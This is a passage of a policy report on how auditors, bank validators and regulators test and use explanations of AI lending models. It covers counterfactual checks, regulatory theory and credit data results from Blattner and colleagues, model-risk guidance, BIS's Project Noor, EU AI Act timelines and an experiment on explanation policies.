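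An auditor can test a written justification in the same way. Suppose a language model grades a loan "substandard" and its written justification is that the appraisal was old. The auditor changes only the date of the appraisal and collects 30 new grades. If almost all of them are still "substandard", the justification is wrong or incomplete. The auditor then restores the date and changes only the postcode. Because the date and the postcode may each be enough to produce the grade, the auditor should also change both together.

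Thirty responses are enough to detect a large effect, but a smaller effect could still be unfair to thousands of borrowers. The auditor needs about 200 responses to each version to detect a rise in refusals from 10% to 20% with 80% power.

The audited company may also supply misleading explanations, or change the model's behaviour during the audit to hide unfairness, as *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* assumes it might. If the company provides a counterfactual, the auditor can query the model with it to confirm that the output changes, and then search for a closer one. In the earlier example, the company might claim that the nearest approved applicant has an income of 8.75 and the same neighbourhood score. The auditor could disprove this by finding a closer applicant, with an income of 7.4 and a neighbourhood score of 6.8, who also gets a loan.

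If a company uses a different model to answer auditors' queries than it uses for customers, auditors learn nothing about the model customers face. The auditor should therefore take a random sample of past decisions from the company's records, submit the same inputs again and compare the outputs with the recorded decisions.

None of the experiments described here recruited a bank's model validators or internal auditors, so there is little basis for predicting how much explanations would help them. An internal auditor could test this by mixing sound and deliberately defective copies of a loan model into the validators' normal work. The validators would judge each copy from test results alone, then judge it again after seeing the explanation. The bank could use their false alarms on the sound copies to decide how much weight to give their later rejections.

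## Regulators and supervisors who receive explanations

A bank's validators can query its loan model as often as they like, but a supervisor, an official who oversees individual banks for a regulator, usually sees only the bank's description of the model. That description can capture most of what the model does and still omit what matters for the supervisor's decision. Economists have worked out when this happens, but there is little evidence on how officials use explanations. Most laws that require explanations do not require firms to check whether anyone understood them.

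### Five possible decisions

A regulator who has read an explanation can approve the model, set conditions, demand a repair, open a case against the firm or do nothing. An evaluation needs a separate measure for each of these decisions.

| Decision | When it is right | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The model has no serious defect | Share of sound models approved, and days taken |
| Set conditions | The model is sound for some uses only | Whether the conditions cover the weak uses and leave the others alone |
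| Demand a repair | The firm can fix the defect | Whether the demand names the real defect, and whether a retest still finds it |
| Open a case | The firm may have broken a rule | Share of cases that find a breach |
| Do nothing | No problem justifies the cost of acting | Share of defective models among those left alone |

Wrong decisions not to act on a model stay hidden, because nobody investigates the model afterwards. A regulator can estimate how common these mistakes are by re-examining a random sample of the models it took no action on.

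The value of an explanation also depends on when a regulator receives it. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, distinguish checks made before a firm trains a model, between training and use, and after use begins. Explanations are probably most useful between training and use, when the model exists but has not yet made any real decisions for the regulator to examine.

Regulators have limited staff, so flagging more models does not always help. Suppose an authority oversees 210 models, ten of them defective, and can investigate 15 a year. Without explanations, its supervisors flag five defective models and ten sound ones, and investigate them all. With explanations, they flag eight defective models and 30 sound ones. If they choose 15 of those 38 at random, they will investigate only about three defective models. The explanations would be worth having only if they also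 showed which flagged models to examine first.

Experiments with regulators are rare for practical reasons. An authority may have only a handful of people who review models, the files are confidential, and one decision can involve several officials over many months. Treating similar banks differently for an experiment could also be unfair. Using closed cases would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could remove the bank's name, plant a defect in some copies of the file, and ask supervisors from several authorities to choose one of the five actions before and after reading an explanation. A panel would first have to agree on the right action for each file.

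### When a good summary misses the problem

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse a regulator who oversees a lender but cannot take in the lender's whole model. The regulator sees a simplified description, which is a linear regression of the model's scores on a few chosen variables. It shows how much the score changes, on average, with each of them. The process has three steps:

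1. The regulator chooses which variables the description will cover and what weights it will accept on them.
2. The lender trains any model it likes, as long as the description has those weights.
3. The lender therefore follows the regulator's wishes on the variables in the description and its own wishes on everything else.

This example is adapted from the paper, with invented numbers. A model predicts each applicant's chance of repaying a loan. The lender and the regulator agree that a past default, which half of the applicants have, should lower the prediction by 20 percentage points. They disagree about home-equity lines, which are credit secured on the borrower's house and which 30% of applicants have. These applicants repay more often than others in good years and less often in a recession. The lender thinks mostly about good years and wants to add 4 points for a home-equity line. The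 regulator worries about recessions and wants to subtract 6. Hundreds of other details also affect the prediction, with a combined variance of 60, and the two sides agree on how to use them. All the inputs are unrelated to one another.

The regulator's loss is the average squared gap between the model's predictions and the ones the regulator would prefer:

- **No oversight:** The 30% of applicants with home-equity lines get predictions that are 10 points too high. The loss is 0.3 × 10² = 30.
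- **The best one-variable summary:** Past default accounts for 61% of the variation in the lender's predictions and home-equity lines for only 2%, so this summary covers past default. The two sides already agree about that. The regression also includes the average prediction, so the regulator can at least make the lender lower every prediction by 3 points. Applicants with home-equity lines are then 7 points too high and everyone else is 3 points too low. The loss is (0.3 × 7²) + (0.7 × 3²) = 21.
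- **A targeted description:** The regulator asks about home-equity lines and requires a weight of −6. The loss is zero, even though the description says almost nothing about how the model usually works.
- **A ban on complex models:** The lender may use only past default. The regulator can now see and control the whole model, but the model ignores the other details and the real risk of home-equity lines. The loss is 60 + (0.3 × 0.7 × 6²) = 67.6.

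The ban does the most harm here because it removes hundreds of useful details to settle a disagreement about one. More generally, Blattner and colleagues prove that overseeing a complex model through a description is better for the regulator than requiring a simple model when:

disagreement that the description misses < part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple model misses

A ban can still be the better policy. If the other details had a variance of 10 instead of 60, the ban's loss would be 17.6, lower than the loss of 21 from describing past default. A ban could have a lower loss than even the best available description if the disagreement were spread over too many variables for a short description to cover.

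This result is a reason for caution about popular explanation tools, such as charts that rank inputs by overall importance. These charts are designed to summarise a model's usual behaviour, so they may leave out the input that a regulator most needs to see.

### A test with credit-card data

In a 2023 revision of the paper, Blattner and colleagues tested the theory on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's complex model used 518 variables to predict repayment. The regulator, who wanted a smaller gap between minority applicants and others, could see a description covering five variables. The last column shows the average squared error of the predictions.

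| Model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average scores (points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no oversight | 4.55 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, with the best summary | 0.87 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, with a targeted description | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |

The targeted description almost eliminated the gap in approvals, and the model still predicted repayment better than either simple model. However, the approval result depends on the chosen cut-off, an 85% chance of repaying. Average scores still differed by 4 points, slightly more than with the simple model the regulator would choose. That could matter if the lender also used the scores to set interest rates.

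In a second test, where the regulator cared about accuracy in a recession, targeting the description hardly mattered. The error in a recession was 0.1555 with a targeted description and 0.1564 with the best summary, compared with 0.1778 without oversight and 0.1752 with the regulator's choice of simple model. The paper concludes that both sides prefer the complex model with a description to a simple one, which is true if the regulator chooses the simple model. But under the weights the paper gives the lender, the published errors imply that the lender would do better with a simple model of its own choosing, so lenders may not welcome this kind of oversight.

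The theory also assumes that the regulator knows where its interests differ from the lender's and what its own ideal model would look like, because it needs both to set the right weights. A description aimed at racial gaps may not reveal that the lender underestimates recession risk, so a regulator with several concerns may need several descriptions. The lender in the theory describes its model truthfully, but a real firm might supply a misleading explanation. In these tests, a computer applied the weights, so no official had to read or understand a description.

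A regulator could avoid descriptions by waiting to see how many borrowers default. But Blattner and colleagues point out in an earlier draft that defaults may rise because the lender took too much risk or because a recession began. They add that if the regulator punished every lender with high defaults, a careful lender might protect itself by refusing all risky applicants, including many who would have repaid.

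### Guidance that assumes someone can explain the model

Most supervisors work under guidance that predates such complex models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six guidance documents on model risk for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The documents came from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Only a couple mention explainability, but many provisions across the six depend on it. Under these provisions, directors and senior managers should understand models well enough to challenge them, developers should document the theory, assumptions and limitations, and independent validators should judge whether the design is sound. Under the 2011 US guidance, business staff should also be able to question a model's assumptions when its output makes no sense.

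A bank can meet these expectations for a regression with ten weights, but not in the same way for a neural network with billions of parameters, because nobody can trace the network's output back to understandable rules. Language models are also difficult because they generate words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. Techniques such as SHAP and LIME help only partly, because a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation.

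Under the guidance, riskier models should also get more intensive checks, and complexity makes a model riskier. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it.

Buying a model from another company makes this worse. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. Regulators disagree about how to treat such models. Under the Emirati guidance, a bought model is not fit for purpose if the firm does not fully understand it, while the Japanese guidance accepts that validators may have to work with the best information available.

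Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose letting firms trade some explainability for performance. A firm would first have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. If the complex model clearly performed much better and fell only slightly short of the explainability standard, the regulator could allow it with safeguards. These could include human oversight, frequent tests of whether outputs are stable, and a "circuit breaker" that stops the model in extreme conditions.

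The paper suggests tighter limits on models that calculate capital, the funds a bank must have to absorb losses. One option is a higher output floor, a minimum that applies whatever the model calculates. The international Basel III rules set the floor at 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. If the formula gives $100 million and the bank's model gives $50 million, the bank needs $72.5 million. An 85% floor would raise that to $85 million, which would limit the damage from an error that nobody could explain.

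This is a reasonable alternative to a ban, but much depends on how the regulator measures performance. A loan model can predict well through years of growth and fail in the first recession, and this possibility is the source of the disagreement in the home-equity example. The paper does ask firms to compare models in a variety of scenarios. Human oversight is a less convincing safeguard, because people often accept wrong advice and are less likely to notice an error without an adequate explanation. A regulator could require the firm's staff to pass a test of catching planted errors before it grants approval.

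### Project Noor

Supervisors may also get tools to examine models for themselves. BIS's *Project Noor* (2025) describes a planned prototype that supervisors could use to check how transparent, fair and robust a financial firm's AI model is. The BIS Innovation Hub in Hong Kong leads the work with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. Firms would remain responsible for explaining their models, but supervisors could form an independent opinion.

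Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project* reported that the partners would consult the banking industry over the following 12 months. The project page, last updated in August 2025, lists the work as ongoing. It gives no test results and does not say whether the partners will measure supervisors' decisions. To do so, they could give supervisors files on sound and defective models, providing the prototype for half of the files and only the bank's own explanation for the rest. Theory suggests also comparing a display that ranks inputs by overall importance with one that focuses on a particular concern, such as recession risk.

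### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties to explain on high-risk systems. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, but not a model that grades loans to property companies. Three articles matter most here:

- **Article 13** requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately.
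- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system.
- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system in a decision that significantly harms their interests. The organisation must explain clearly what part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

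Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them and cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*, the start date for uses such as credit scoring moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

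It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The amended Article 113, which sets the dates, does not list it among the postponed provisions, so it appears to apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It is uncertain whether anyone can use the right before then.

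People in the EU already have a separate right to an explanation under data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that such a customer is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed list of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

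The words "actually applied" imply that the explanation must be faithful and not merely convincing.

The US Federal Reserve's revised 2026 guidance is newer than the documents that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed. It treats interpretability measures as an option and, as supervisory guidance, is not binding in the way a law is.

| Source of the duty | Who receives the explanation | In force in December 2026? | Evidence that the recipient understood or could act? |
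|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Organisations using the system | No | Not required, though they must be able to interpret the output |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing the system | No | No set test, though they must be able to understand and intervene |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision | Apparently, but its effect is uncertain | Not required; the explanation must be "clear and meaningful" |
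| Data protection law, after the 2025 ruling | People subject to an automated decision | Yes | Not required, though the explanation must be intelligible and help them contest the decision |
| US model-risk guidance | Mainly bank staff and supervisors | Yes, as guidance | Not required |

Article 14 comes closest to the outcomes an evaluator would measure, because it concerns what people can do as well as what they receive. A firm could show that it complies by testing whether its staff notice and override wrong outputs. The article does not prescribe such a test, but technical standards could. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. The committees drafting the others still have time to include tests with users.

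### What happens when a policy requires explanations

A rule can only help if the people who build AI systems know how to follow it. Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested whether they do in two experiments with 194 graduate students, most of whom had experience in data science or software engineering. The students received a model that checks images of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease caused by diabetes. They had about eight hours to write explanations of the model as a whole and of an individual result.

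In the first experiment, 124 students received one of six versions of a policy, written as either a single sentence or a detailed list of requirements. Some versions said the purpose was to help people work with AI, some said it was to preserve their dignity, and some gave no purpose. Students had to assess their own compliance, but their grades did not depend on it. In the second experiment, 70 students received the detailed policy and lost marks if they did not follow it. They also learned that the general explanation was for nurses and the individual one for patients.

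The policy's length and purpose made little difference in the first experiment. Students mostly wrote what came naturally, such as accuracy figures, and often ignored the policy's other requirements. Many claimed to have complied when they plainly had not, which is a reason for regulators to be cautious about relying on firms' own assessments.

Enforcement increased compliance with almost every requirement, including the duty to describe the tool's limitations. Even with enforcement, only 47% of students gave a way to report misuse or harm, and only 20% said which personal data the tool had used.

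The explanations improved mainly in how well they fitted the tool's actual use. For example, a useful handbook warns nurses about groups of patients for whom the tool is less accurate, instead of only listing accuracy by group. In the first experiment, at least two-thirds (calculated from the published percentages) of the general explanations for nurses ignored the context of use. With enforcement, 24% did. The explanations for patients remained poor, and 79% still ignored the context, often leaving out what the result meant for the patient or what to do next.

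Enforcement did not make the explanations significantly easier to understand. About 88% of all explanations required knowledge of machine learning. Among explanations for patients, the share fell only slightly, from 87.7% to 85.7%. Many used terms such as "confusion matrix" or highlighted parts of an image without saying what the highlights meant. One student objected that "perfect English and documentation skills aren't typically required of software experts."

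Nahar and colleagues compared students from different semesters, and the second group also knew who their readers were, so enforcement may not explain the whole improvement. The second policy left out the requirement to name the organisation responsible for the tool, and the share of students who named it hardly changed, which supports enforcement as part of the explanation. Professional developers might do better than the students, because they may know more about medicine or have colleagues who do. The researchers judged the explanations themselves and did not test them on nurses or patients.

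Even a precise requirement can measure the wrong thing. The detailed policy asked for text that someone with an eighth-grade education (about age 14) could read, and the researchers checked this with a standard formula:

grade level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Only four of the explanations for patients passed. One of the better ones began, "Your eye scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy, a serious condition." That sentence has 10 words and 25 syllables, so on its own it scores 17.8, the level of a university graduate. The explanation then described the disease in simpler words and told the patient to see an eye specialist urgently. The long medical name worsens the explanation's score, and the formula doesn't measure the value of the advice.

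A regulator could instead require firms to test an explanation on the people it is meant for. The firm might ask 50 patients, or 50 rejected borrowers, what the decision was, what the main reason was and what they could do next. If 40 answered correctly, the share of all recipients who could do so would probably lie between 67% and 89%. A test of this size would be precise enough to identify an explanation that most people cannot use, and would cost far less than a full experiment.
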